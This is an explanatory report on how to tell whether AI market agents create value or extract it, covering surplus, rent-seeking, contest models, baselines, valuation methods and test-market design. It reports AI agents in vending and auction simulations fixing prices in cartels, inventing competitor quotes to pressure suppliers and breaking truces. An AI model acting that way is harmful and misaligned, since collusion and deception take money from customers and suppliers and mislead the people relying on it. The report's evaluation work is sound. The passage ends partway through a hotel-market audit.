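# Evaluating AI Agents for Extractive versus Value-Creating Strategies in Markets

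## Creating value and extracting it

An AI agent is a program that takes a goal from a person or firm, its principal, and then plans and acts on that goal with little supervision. These agents now set prices, bargain, shop, place advertisements and trade. They can earn money for their principals by arranging exchanges that also benefit the other side, or by taking it at other people's expense. Evaluating a market agent largely means working out how much of its income comes from each.

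AI agents can create value by arranging trades that benefit both sides, and they can extract it by fixing prices. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a one-week classified-ads market among 69 of its employees, with Claude doing all the buying and selling. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), one employee wanted a bicycle of any kind, and another had a ten-year-old folding bike in need of repair. Their agents found each other in a chat channel and agreed on $65. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI models run rival vending machines at the same location, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices. Futurism reported that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that the model wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"

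Economists compare such cases by their *surplus*, which is what a trade is worth to a party beyond what that party gives up. Nobody recorded how much either employee really valued the bike, so suppose it was worth $20 to the owner and $90 to the buyer. At a price of $65, the owner gains $45 and the buyer gains $25. *Total surplus*, the sum over everyone the trade affects, rises by $70, the gap between the two valuations, so the sale is positive-sum.

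The price does not affect that $70 surplus. Anthropic ran four versions of its market in parallel. In one of them, a smaller model called Claude Haiku 4.5 acted for the seller, and the same bike went to the same buyer for $38. On the invented valuations, the seller now gains $18 and the buyer $52. The $27 difference between the two sale prices is a *transfer*, a zero-sum change that moves surplus from one party to another and leaves the total as it was.

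The price floor also destroys value. Suppose (again with made-up numbers) that a bottle of water costs $1 to supply, and that competing machines would sell 100 bottles at $1.50 but sell only 60 at $3. The 60 remaining customers pay $90 more in total, which is a transfer. The other 40 valued a bottle at, say, $2.25 on average, $1.25 more than it cost to supply, so $50 of surplus is lost when they don't buy. This is *deadweight loss*. It arises when a worthwhile trade fails to happen, as here, or when a wasteful one goes through, for instance because a lie persuaded someone to buy a thing worth less to them than it cost to make. The machines end up $70 richer and the customers $120 poorer, so the cartel is very profitable for the machines but negative-sum overall.

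An *extractive strategy* is one whose profit comes mainly from others' losses rather than from an increase in total surplus. The definition includes "mainly" because most real strategies profit from both sources.

A *rent* is income above what it took to bring a good, a service or an effort to the market. In David Henderson's example, from Econlib's encyclopedia entry on the subject, a person who earns $150,000 in a job but would stay in it for $130,000 receives $20,000 in rent. There is nothing wrong with earning a rent or with asking for a raise, which the employer can refuse. *Rent-seeking* is spending effort or money to win or keep a rent without adding to total surplus. Henderson uses the term only for lobbying governments and would rather call it "privilege seeking". The wider sense is more useful for market agents, which can waste a lot of resources without lobbying a government.

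### Where the idea comes from

In the 1950s economists began to measure the harm that monopolies do, and their estimates were embarrassingly small. One estimate for the United States was 0.07 percent of national product, and another was 0.01 percent. The economists counted only the deadweight loss, because they considered the higher price paid by the remaining customers a transfer that cost society nothing. In 1962 the economist Robert Mundell warned that unless the tools were re-examined, someone would conclude that economics had "ceased to be important". Gordon Tullock quoted the warning at the start of his 1967 article *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, then challenged the assumption that such transfers cost society nothing.

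Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, retells his argument with the example of a firm that faces tough competition and earns almost nothing. Without rivals, it would earn a monopoly profit of $100. If it can drive them out, or get the government to keep them out, for $99, it will spend the money. Its books then show a profit of $1, and a statistician reading them would think the monopoly too small to worry about, although $99 has gone into a fight over who gets the money. Theft is similar in that the stolen goods merely change hands, but the thief invests in stealing and the potential victim invests in not being robbed, and neither investment produces anything. Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, explains that transfers become social costs when people spend real resources to capture them.

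Three journals turned the article down. Two of them said it was wrong, and the third said everybody knew it already.

Anne Krueger reached the same idea independently and named it rent-seeking. *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) looked at countries that capped imports and handed out licences to import. Where officials allotted licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms had reason to expand their factories even while their existing machines stood idle. Where officials divided licences among all the wholesalers who applied, too many small wholesalers set up shop. Where officials decided case by case, firms travelled to the capital, hired the officials' relatives, or paid bribes. Krueger pointed out that even bribes, which look like pure transfers, waste resources, because bribe income makes government posts more attractive and people then spend years on degrees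 and in unemployment competing for them.

Her model shows how far this can go. Workers leave farming to chase licences until average earnings in importing, winners and losers taken together, have fallen to the farm wage *w*. If the labour of *L* people goes into the chase, the licences' total rents *R* then satisfy

*R* = *w* × *L*.

The rents equal the wages those people could have earned growing food, so their full value is wasted, on top of the deadweight loss from the import cap. If farm wages would fall as people returned to the land, the formula overstates the loss somewhat. Krueger put the rents at 7.3 percent of national income in India in 1964, and those from import licences alone at about 15 percent of national product in Turkey in 1968. These figures measure the waste only if competition for the rents was complete, which she argued was likely but did not test. Henderson notes that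 Tullock himself later suspected that spending on rent-seeking in democracies was not very large.

Krueger wrote in passing that most people who seek rents do not think of themselves as doing so, and that firms seek rents alongside ordinary production, with the same staff. An evaluator should expect the same of agents. A single agent will both create and extract value in a single afternoon, and its own account of its motives will not be enough to determine which actions created value and which extracted it.

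Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, argued that the balance between creating value and extracting it depends mostly on the rules. He defined entrepreneurs as people who are ingenious in adding to their own "wealth, power, and prestige", and observed that this definition does not require them to be useful. They may invent a product, discover an unused legal gambit that diverts rents to whoever exploits it first, or take up organised crime. Baumol called the first activity productive and the others unproductive or destructive. He held that the supply of enterprising people varies much less between societies than how they use their talent, which depends on the payoffs on offer.

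Baumol's evidence is historical. Rome honoured wealth from land, moneylending and public office, and looked down on commerce. Cicero, an honest governor by the standards of the day, made 2.2 million sesterces in legitimate profits from one posting. In Japan, a firm that wanted to sue a competitor on antitrust grounds needed permission from a regulator, which rarely gave it. American law offered triple damages, which gave executives a reason to spend their time on lawsuits. Baumol conceded that such examples prove nothing, and what happened in Rome could have had other causes. But his claim applies rather well to software. An agent told to maximise profit fits his definition of an entrepreneur more closely than most people do, although it does not seek prestige. If he is right, any test of such an agent also tests the rules of the market around it, and an agent that behaves well in one market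 may not do so in another.

### Why profit, law and manners are poor guides

Profit alone doesn't show whether an agent created value or extracted it. An extra $27 from harder bargaining raises a bank balance by the same amount as an extra $27 from finding a keener buyer. In a later round of the vending simulation, three models ran competing machines for a simulated year, and Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That figure combines what the model earned by stocking things people wanted with what it gained by other means, which included inventing competitor quotes to use on suppliers and scheming to coordinate prices, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Low profit doesn't show that an agent created value either.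 A seller who undercuts everyone may create a great deal of surplus and keep almost none of it, but Tullock's monopolist also kept only $1 while extracting value.

Legality does not reliably separate extraction from value creation either. Krueger's idle factories were legal, and so is lobbying to keep unlicensed electricians out of the trade. An unlicensed electrician who does sound work for less breaks the law but leaves the customer better off. Even a flagrant offence can extract very little. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a study of AI sellers that could message one another, one agent gave its cost as $65 and proposed that nobody ask less than $66. The exchange scored 10 out of 10 for illegality. A floor one dollar above the seller's own cost would take very little from anyone, though the agent also proposed $70 in the same game, and the $66 proposal alone would justify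 a legal case.

An agent can also deceive its rivals without extracting value from customers, as happened in the vending machine tests. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, which benefited customers by making drinks cheaper. Opus 5 broke 11 truces in the same set of tests. An evaluator who scored only honesty between the agents would rate a cartel that kept its price agreement above one that broke it.

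Aggressiveness is the weakest guide to whether an agent is extracting value. Tough haggling over a bike only shifts surplus between buyer and seller, unless it goes on so long that one of them gives up on a deal that would have suited both. Agents can also extract value politely, for example by forming a cartel. In Anthropic's market, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on what it paid, or on its sale prices once the analysis accounted for higher asking prices.

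Several ordinary business practices resist sorting altogether until one knows the details:

- *Price discrimination* means charging different buyers different prices for the same thing. If the water cartel kept its $3 price for the 60 who will pay it and offered the other 40 a discount, the lost trades would come back and total surplus would rise. Starting from competition at $1.50, however, a seller who learns what each customer can bear and charges exactly that adds nothing and takes everything. The verdict depends on what would have happened otherwise.
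- *Arbitrage*, buying where a thing is cheap and selling where it is dear, moves goods toward people who value them more. Paying heavily to do it an instant before someone else who was about to do it anyway adds next to nothing.
- A *patent* lets an inventor charge a monopoly price. If the invention would not exist without that income, the income is no rent at all, by the definition above. If five firms were about to find it, much of their spending goes on who gets there first. Baumol mentions models of such races in which the winner takes everything and a close second gets nothing.
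- *Persuasive advertising* can introduce buyers to something they will like. It can also consist of two firms spending equal sums to win the same customers from each other, and Tullock notes that economists had long seen it as a way to keep new firms out. The awkward case is an advertisement that changes what people want, since it leaves open whether the old wants or the new ones should count.

Baumol had the same trouble classifying takeovers and lawsuits. Takeovers discipline bad managers but are also used to extort payments from good ones, and he saw no easy rule that would stop the extortion without hampering the discipline. Evaluators therefore have to classify a strategy by what each person gains or loses compared with a stated alternative.

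### What is particular to AI agents

Everything so far applies to people. Agents differ in a few ways that change the problem, sometimes in the evaluator's favour.

AI agents pursue an objective that somebody wrote down or trained into them, and that objective leaves things out. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare this to a contract, which can never cover every contingency, and conclude that agents are optimisers although nobody can be sure what they are optimising. When a person buys something, the purchase is some evidence that they wanted it. When an agent buys it for them, the completed trade is weaker evidence that surplus exists. One agent in Anthropic's market, for example, bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

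A principal can also choose how readily an agent settles. It has long been known that a negotiator gains by sending a delegate who is less eager to settle, but a human delegate can be adjusted only so far. Hadfield and Koh worry that this limit mostly disappears with software. If each side picks an agent that holds out for more, deals that would have suited both fall through, and the surplus is lost even though each principal chose sensibly.

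The scale and speed of agents can help or harm markets. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that the main promise of agents is to lower transaction costs, the costs of searching, negotiating and checking that prevent many worthwhile trades today. They give job applications as a cautionary example. Software has made applying take almost no effort, each applicant is right to use it, and many firms now report receiving several times as many applications as before. Most of the extra effort may cancel out, even though no one is cheating.

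AI agents can be copied, which helps evaluators but creates a risk for markets. Anthropic could run the same people's agents through the same market four times, changing only the model, which no one can do with human traders. This makes the $38 and $65 bike sales comparable. In a real market, however, many buyers may rely on copies of one model. Hadfield and Koh point out that buying agents' mistakes cancel out in prices when they are independent and not biased in one direction, but copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. An agent may also serve someone other than its user, such as the platform that supplied it or a seller who has learned to steer it.

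### Four routes to extraction

Agents could extract in any number of ways, but four have attracted most of the experiments.

Collusion has the same effect as a price floor, because sellers who should compete keep prices up together, with or without an explicit agreement. Some current models collude readily. In internal business simulations at the testing company Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, according to the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

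Deceiving a counterparty means making false statements or misleading omissions that change what the other side agrees to. The same model falsely told a supplier that it had "a competing distributor quoting lower". If the supplier would have sold anyway, the lie only moves surplus from one firm to the other. It destroys surplus if it causes a trade that should not have happened or makes suppliers spend money checking what agents tell them.

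Capturing attention means profiting by steering what a buyer, or the buyer's agent, notices and picks, without improving the product. Anthropic's market was friendly and gave little opportunity for this, but its organisers warned that optimising for AI agents' attention could become a powerful tool and might not benefit people, just as online shops built around human attention have had substantial downsides.

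Of the four routes, races for priority are the closest to Tullock's original point. The prize goes to whoever is first in a queue, or first to reach a mispriced share or a loophole, and somebody would have won it anyway. Each contestant spends resources to be slightly faster than the rest. This route is the hardest to detect in a single agent's conduct, because a fast agent that breaks no rule and deceives nobody just looks like a good one. The waste is visible only in the contestants' total spending.

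## Measuring who gains and who loses

To work out who gained from a simple sale, an evaluator needs three numbers: what the good is worth to the buyer, what it costs the seller to supply, and the price. Take a buyer who values a good at 100 and a seller who can supply it for 60. The buyer's surplus is the value minus the price, minus the *outside option*, which is whatever the buyer would get by walking away. The seller's surplus is the price minus the cost. Together they come to

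(value − price − outside option) + (price − cost) = value − cost − outside option.

The price cancels out when the buyer's and seller's gains are added together, because the seller receives whatever the buyer pays. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, use this fact to score deals in a simulated hotel market, where both sides score zero if they fail to agree.

Suppose for now that the buyer has no alternative, so the outside option is zero. At a price of 80, each side gains 20, for a total surplus of 40. At 95, the buyer gains 5 and the seller gains 35, so the total is unchanged and the difference of 15 is a transfer from buyer to seller. At 110, the buyer refuses to trade and the entire surplus is lost. The price therefore affects total surplus only when it changes who trades or what they trade.

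In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran AI pricing agents in a market where all customers buy from the cheapest seller. The sellers' joint profit rises in step with the price, up to a ceiling, so a higher price moves surplus from customers to sellers without destroying any.

Now suppose the seller will sell the good only with an extra that is worth 5 to the buyer and costs 15 to supply. The bundle is worth 105 and costs 75, so the extra reduces the total by 10, to 30. But if the seller charges 98 for the bundle, it earns 23, compared with 20 from selling the plain good at 80. The buyer still accepts because the purchase leaves it a surplus of 7. An evaluator who looked only at profit and completed sales would call this an improvement.

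The outside option is easy to get wrong. Suppose the buyer could have bought something similar from a rival and come away with a surplus of 15. A sale at 80 then improves the buyer's position by only 5, and the buyer will refuse any price above 85. If the rival would have earned 10 on the sale it lost, that is a loss to a third party. The deal has added 40 − 15 − 10 = 15 to total surplus, a good deal less than 40. (The seller's own alternatives belong in the cost. A used bike costs its owner whatever keeping it was worth.)

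With the missing pieces added, the full account is

total surplus = value − cost − outside option + effects on third parties − resources spent on winning the deal.

Effects on third parties can be positive or negative. A platform's fee cancels out, as the price does, if the evaluator counts the platform's revenue. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) adds platform revenue to consumer surplus and seller profits for this reason. If the evaluator leaves the platform out, a fee of 5 looks like a loss of 5 in total value.

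Resources spent on the deal include advertising work, haggling time and computing. Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, simulates an AI buyer choosing between two sellers' subscription contracts, and subtracts the buyer's computing cost and each seller's cost of complicating its contract. The sellers pay that cost whether or not they make the sale.

### When sellers fight over the sale

Suppose two sellers offer the same good at a price of 80, and each has a cost of 60. Whichever makes the sale earns a rent of 20. The buyer doesn't care who wins, but each seller's agent can improve its chances by spending money, for instance on computing power to answer the buyer's request first. Gordon Tullock gave economists a standard model of such contests. In its simplest form, each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

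If one seller spends *x* and the other spends *y*, the first expects a profit of

20 × *x* / (*x* + *y*) − *x*.

It should keep spending until one more unit of money brings in exactly one more unit of expected prize. Setting the derivative with respect to *x* to zero gives

20 × *y* / (*x* + *y*)² = 1.

The two sellers are identical, so in equilibrium they spend the same amount. Setting *y* = *x* in the condition gives 20 / (4*x*) = 1, so *x* = 5. Each seller spends 5, wins half the time and expects to make 10 − 5 = 5. Together they spend 10, which is half the rent, and total surplus falls from 40 to 30. The buyer still pays 80 and sees nothing unusual.

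Neither seller can gain by changing its spending alone. A seller that cut its spending to 2 would save 3, but its chance of winning would fall from one half to two sevenths, lowering its expected prize by about 4.3. Both would gain if they agreed to spend less, and here that agreement would also raise total surplus. An agreement not to compete on price usually lowers it, so an evaluator who finds agents coordinating has to check what they are coordinating on.

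Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives the general formula, by which *n* identical contestants spend a total of 20 × (*n* − 1) / *n* competing for a prize of 20. Three sellers together waste about 13.3, and ten waste 18. As the number grows, the waste approaches the whole prize. Anne Krueger assumed this complete competition when she estimated the cost of import licences.

The answer also depends on how strongly spending affects the outcome. A more general version of the model raises each contestant's spending to a power before working out the shares. With a power of one half, the two sellers waste 5 between them instead of 10. Evaluators rarely know the right power for a real market, so they should measure what contestants spend and use the formula only as a rough guide.

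Some of that spending isn't waste. If a seller pays a platform 5 for a better position in the search results, the payment is a transfer to the platform. The loss to society is the labour, computing and electricity used in competing for the position. If that competition gets the buyer a faster delivery, the value of the faster delivery counts too.

### Compared with what?

Every gain or loss is a difference from some alternative. Suppose a seller's agent finds the buyer and sells the good at 95. Suppose also that sellers who compete without coordinating would charge 70, and that without an agent this seller would charge 80 but find the buyer only half the time. The table compares the result with four baselines.

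| Baseline | Buyer | Seller | Total surplus | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | +5 | +35 | +40 | Creates value |
| Competitive benchmark, price 70 | −25 | +25 | 0 | Extracts value |
| Same market without the agent | −5 | +25 | +20 | Mostly creates value |
| First best, total 40 | depends on price | depends on price | 0 | Wastes nothing |

Everyone else's loss equals the seller's gain minus the change in total surplus. Compared with the third baseline, the seller gains 25, of which 20 is new surplus and 5 comes from the buyer. Compared with the competitive benchmark, all 25 comes from the buyer.

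*No trade* is the weakest baseline, because any sale that both sides understand and accept will beat it. A cartel beats it too.

Studies of collusion usually use the *competitive benchmark*, the price that results when each seller responds as well as it can to the others in a single round, without coordination. This price is at or near cost when sellers offer identical goods, as Bichler and colleagues explain, and higher when their goods differ. The profit-gain index for pricing agents uses this benchmark as its zero point.

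The *first best* is the highest total surplus possible, so the gap between it and the actual surplus shows how much was wasted. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) applies this measure to auctions in which AI agents bid to answer a user's query. In theory, strategic bidding can reduce total surplus to about 63 percent of the first best, though the losses in the paper's simulations were often much smaller. The measure doesn't show how the surplus is divided, because the outcome reaches the first best whether a seller takes the entire 40 or shares it.

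The *same market without the agent* is the natural baseline for someone deciding whether to deploy or allow an agent, but it can mean removing one agent or all of them. In the contest above, a seller whose rival spends 5 gains 5 by letting its own agent compete, so the agent looks useful to its owner if only that agent is removed. If neither seller had an agent and the buyer picked at random, each would have an expected payoff of 10, so having both agents in the market makes the two sellers worse off.

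Removing an agent from a market, or changing how it chooses, also changes what everyone else does. Ning tested two ways of helping the AI buyer: letting it use a calculator and giving it the correct total price of each contract. On a fixed set of equally weighted offers, the calculator led to the best choice 84 percent of the time, against 69 percent for the price totals, and left consumers with more surplus. Ning then worked out which offers would be profitable for sellers facing each kind of buyer. In the equilibrium worst for consumers, the ranking reversed, and consumers kept 53.06 with the price totals and 32.92 with the calculator.

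Some of that advantage may have come from the sellers' profits. Ning notes that lower payments can benefit consumers without saving society an equal amount. When Ning resampled the contract scenarios and solved for equilibrium again each time, the consumers' advantage ranged from −13.3 to 33.8, so even its sign is uncertain.

It helps to report several baselines at once. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulation in which AI assistants order from AI-run businesses, compares its agents with three simple rules: choosing at random among businesses that stock the right items, choosing the cheapest of those businesses, and choosing at random among businesses that meet every requirement. It also includes a perfect-search version, in which the assistant starts with the three best matches. Coming close to the results of this perfect-search version would prove much more than beating a random choice,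 which proves little.

### Where the values come from

All of this assumes that the evaluator knows the good is worth 100. There are three ways to find out, and they fail differently.

In a simulation, the evaluator assigns the values and can therefore calculate every surplus exactly, even if the agents don't know those values. But the assigned values may not resemble anyone's real preferences. If the designer gives buyers poor outside options, for example, they will accept almost anything and the market will look healthy. The evaluator can check for this by rerunning the test with different values to see whether the result holds.

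With real people, the simplest method is to ask them what they would pay. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies that compared people's answers with what they would pay when real money was at stake. The stated figure was 21 percent too high on average. The percentage error in surplus can be much larger, because surplus is a difference between two numbers. If our buyer's true value is 100 but the buyer claims 121, the evaluator will calculate a total surplus of 61 instead of 40. A sale at 110 would appear to benefit the buyer by 11, when the buyer would actually lose 10.

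Many marketing researchers prefer an indirect method, in which people choose among products with different features and prices and the researcher infers the value of each feature from their choices. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that this method overstated values by about 10 percentage points more than direct questions did.

Estimates of what a good is worth to buyers are better when buyers have a reason to tell the truth. In a Becker–DeGroot–Marschak lottery, the buyer states the most they would pay, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the stated amount, the buyer must buy at that price. A buyer who values the good at 100 may have to pay 110 after stating 120, or miss the chance to buy at 95 after stating 90, so stating the true value is the best policy. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so bidding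 below the true value likewise gains nothing. Both methods cost more than a survey and need a finished product that the experimenter can sell.

Real incentives don't remove every error. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the measured value depends on which of the two amounts the evaluator asks for. A few extreme answers can also greatly shift the average. *How much is social media worth?* (Corrigan, Alhabash and colleagues, 2018) reports real auctions that paid people to leave Facebook. The mean bid for a week was $38.83, and the median was $15.

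What people see before the question may also affect their answers. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) reviewed 53 studies of whether seeing an irrelevant number first changes the price people name. Early studies found strong effects, but later effects were weaker and less consistent. An evaluator should still ask about value before a sales agent mentions a price.

The third method is to infer values from behaviour. Cohen, Hahn and colleagues, in *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*, used almost 50 million observations from Uber. According to UChicago News, the app rounds its surge prices up or down, so riders in similar conditions sometimes faced different prices, and the researchers could see how many still took the ride. They estimated that riders gained about $1.60 of surplus for each dollar they spent in 2015. Lam and Liu (2017), in *Demand and Consumer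 Surplus in the On-demand Economy*, studied Uber and Lyft in New York with a model that let riders switch to taxis or public transport, and estimated a surplus of 72 cents per dollar. The two studies used different data and models, so both estimates could be right, but an evaluator who borrowed either figure for another setting could be off by a factor of two.

Inferring value from purchases is riskier still when an AI agent does the buying, as the duplicate snowboard in Anthropic's market showed. Suppose an agent pays 95 for our good on behalf of someone who values it at 50. The principal loses 45, the seller gains 35, and total surplus falls by 10, but an evaluator who inferred value from the purchase would conclude that the good was worth at least 95 to the principal. For purchases made by agents, the evaluator therefore needs another source for the principal's values.

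### Objections to the method

Total surplus counts a unit of money the same whoever receives it. A common justification is the Kaldor–Hicks test, which treats a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The test doesn't require the winners to pay, which is a fair criticism of it. If a unit of money matters twice as much to a poor buyer as to the seller's owners, raising the price from 80 to 95 gives the owners 15 units, but the buyer's loss is equivalent to the owners losing 30. This is a practical concern for AI agents, because *Agentic Inequality* (2025) argues that the party with the weaker agent may come out of negotiations worse off.

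Evaluators should report each group's surplus separately and let readers apply their own weights. An extractive strategy, as defined earlier, needn't reduce total surplus, so a pure transfer still counts as extraction. People still disagree about how large the weights should be and whether to correct unfair outcomes through market rules or through taxes and benefits, and economists can't settle these questions by measuring more carefully.

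High prices may also be the reason a product exists, as with patents. Suppose our good cost 200 to develop and there are ten identical buyers. If competition pushes the price down to 60, the cost of supplying each unit, the developer can't recover the 200 and would not have started. At 80 it earns 20 on each sale and breaks even, so none of that income is rent. At 95 it earns 350, of which 150 is rent. An evaluator who looked only at the cost of supplying one more unit would count all 350 as rent.

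Contests need the same care, because some of them create value. Corchón notes that a planner concerned with society's welfare would stop many fights over monopoly rights but might subsidise contests in research and development. If our two sellers' combined spending of 10 raised the good's value by more than 10, the race created value. So the evaluator should include development costs and choose a period long enough for the benefits to arrive. It is hard to know how much income the developer needed, because nobody observes the inventions that lower prices would have prevented, and the firms best placed to estimate that income have an interest in overstating it. A claim that high prices will fund future products deserves some suspicion unless it comes with figures for what the firm spent.

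A harder problem, familiar from persuasive advertising, is that the sale may have changed what the buyer wants. A buyer might value a good at 50, talk to a persuasive sales agent, pay 95 and afterwards sincerely value it at 100. If the good cost the seller 60, the buyer lost 45 and total surplus fell by 10 when measured by the old value, but the buyer gained 5 and total surplus rose by 40 when measured by the new one.

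The standard economic result that competitive markets are efficient doesn't help measure who gains and who loses. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) extends it to markets with AI agents, but the proof assumes that nobody can manipulate another's beliefs or preferences unless prices compensate for it or governance controls it.

An evaluator can partly solve this problem by recording how much the buyer values the good before the conversation and again some weeks later, after correcting any false statements. If the buyer valued the good at 100 only because of a lie about its battery, the corrected value will show the loss. If the buyer's tastes have changed, the evaluator should report the result under both values, and philosophers can reasonably disagree about which one counts. Simulations with fixed values miss the harm from changed tastes, because an agent in them can mislead a buyer about a product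 but can't change what the buyer wants.

Finally, a small test market can look efficient because the people who lose are outside it. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) simulates AI agents bidding for freelance work, and finds that open bidding and flat fees make wages fall faster. In the simulation, clients gain from lower wages and agents lose. The paper warns that the same process could push down the pay of human workers who do similar jobs, but a count of gains and losses within the simulated market would leave those workers out.

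Outsiders can also gain. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which buying agents' distorted choices lower market prices enough to leave consumers better off, even after accounting for the agents' mistakes. An evaluator can widen the market to cover the most obvious outsiders, list those still left out, and say whether they probably gained or lost. The evaluator still has to judge where to draw the boundary, and a firm evaluating its own agent has an incentive to draw it narrowly.

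### What to report

An evaluation should give at least the following:

- the number of worthwhile trades that happened and the number that failed, along with any harmful trades that went through;
- buyer surplus, seller surplus and platform revenue as separate figures, broken down further if some buyers are much poorer than others;
- gains and losses to third parties, with a list of the groups left out;
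- resources spent on winning deals, including what the losers spent;
- total surplus, both as an amount and as a share of the first best;
- the baseline, with the same figures against a second baseline if the verdict might change;
- the source of the values and costs, and the range of results when they vary within plausible limits.

Trade counts and accuracy scores can't replace measures of who gains and who loses. *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025), which simulates markets for personal data, reports buyer and seller surplus, harm to outsiders and total surplus alongside the number of trades, because trading can increase without making people better off in total. Accuracy can also mislead, because a buyer who picks the best offer more often can still do worse on average. In an example from Ning, one buyer picks an offer worth 100 nine times out of ten and otherwise gets nothing, for an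 average of 90. Another picks it only eight times out of ten but otherwise gets 99, for an average of 99.8.

Buyer surplus alone isn't a sufficient measure either. Zhu and Chang tested the same two market rules on two scripted sellers. Buyers gained 44.0 with both sellers, but total surplus fell by 24.5 with one and rose by 18.7 with the other.

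## Building a test market

Most tests of market agents use artificial markets, where the evaluator decides what the goods are worth to each trader, sets the trading rules and can measure surplus exactly. The design needs care, because an artificial market will produce prices and profits even if its agents don't behave as the evaluator assumes.

### The design choices

The first step is to set what the goods are worth to each trader. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a market small enough to check by hand. Four buyers value one unit of a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers can supply one unit each at costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Pairing the highest-value buyer with the lowest-cost seller, and so on, gives gains of 70, 45 and 5. A fourth trade would lose 35, so the first best is three trades with a total surplus of 120. Each agent has access only to its own value or cost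 and the history of earlier trading.

Agents can trade worse when they know more about each other. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price in an auction. When the agents knew only how the others ranked by value or cost, markets of Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6 percent of the maximum gains from trade, and markets of Grok 4.7 agents achieved 97.4 percent. When the instructions included everyone's exact values and costs, the figures fell to 64.1 and 62.1 percent, because the agents demanded better prices and many worthwhile trades failed. If an evaluator reveals values to keep a test simple, the results may therefore reflect that disclosure.

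Knowing the values also lets the evaluator score individual offers. Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer extractive if it raises the proposer's gain but lowers both the other side's gain and the total.

The trading rules matter about as much as the choice of model. Chupilkin ran the same values and costs under five sets of rules, with four models. A call market, which collects sealed prices and matches the highest bids with the lowest asks, reached 88.6 percent of the first best on average. A continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers post offers that others can accept at any time, reached 71.5 percent. Bargaining between random pairs reached 56.4 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100 percent in the call market and 35.2 percent in the continuous auction, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 63.8 and 81.4 percent. Someone who tested these two models in only one of these markets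 would have picked the worse model for the other.

The evaluator also decides which participants are AI agents and which are simple programs. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) mixes language-model traders with two kinds of scripted participants: traders that buy and sell at random, and a dealer that quotes prices at a fixed spread. Scripted participants are predictable and take little compute to run, but they don't adapt when an agent exploits them.

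Replacing all the AI agents with scripts gives a useful comparison. Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026), in *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, simulated households trading solar power. Buyers could get electricity from the grid at 20 cents and sellers could sell to it at 10, which put the equilibrium price at 15. With GPT-5 mini bidding for everyone, the price rose from about 14 cents to 18 over 100 rounds. The amount traded stayed steady, so the rise only transferred gains from buyers to sellers. A buyer's gain per unit fell from 6 cents to 2, and a seller's rose from 4 to 8. But a simple learning program, which mostly repeated whichever price had paid best so far, also settled above equilibrium, at about 16.5. Without the scripted run, an evaluator might have attributed the whole rise above 15 to the language model.

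The simplest script is a random trader. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that submitted random bids and offers. Forbidding these programs to trade at a loss was enough to bring their double auctions close to 100 percent efficiency. A high efficiency score can therefore come from the market's rules rather than the agents' skill. Chupilkin's software applied a similar constraint, lowering any bid above the buyer's value and raising any ask below the seller's cost.

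Instructions should state each agent's goal, and the evaluator should check that the agent understands the rules. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) asked GPT-5.1 comprehension questions, all of which it answered correctly, and varied the sentence describing the agent's objective. The instructions also stated whether the game would last one round or 16. An agent that expects to meet the same counterparties again has reasons to build trust or retaliate that it lacks in a single round. The game also has to run long enough for prices to settle. Five rounds of the electricity market would have missed most of the price rise.

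The test market should have the same communication channels as the market of interest. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers colluded significantly more when they could message each other, so the evaluator should run the test both with and without messaging between sellers.

The last choice is what to log. Chupilkin keeps the models' raw replies as well as the actions the software extracted from them. The software treated unreadable replies as decisions not to trade, so the raw text is needed to tell a refusal from a formatting mistake. Zhu and Chang give another reason to keep full transcripts. Two conversations can end with the same price and profit even though the seller exploited the buyer's private budget in only one of them, so the final figures can't reveal the exploitation.

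### An audit of a simulated hotel market

Zhu and Chang learned much of this from their own experiment, which at first gave a clean positive result. It tested the plausible idea that two platform rules would improve hotel sales between AI agents. One rule blocked questions and answers about the buyer's budget, urgency and outside option. The other kept optional extras, such as breakfast or a high floor, out of the mandatory package so that buyers could decline them.

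The same Qwen2.5 model played both buyer and seller, at sizes of 1.5, 3 and 14 billion parameters. Across 30 invented buyer profiles, the two rules together appeared to raise average total surplus by 87.4 for the smallest model, 35.0 for the middle one and 28.8 for the largest.

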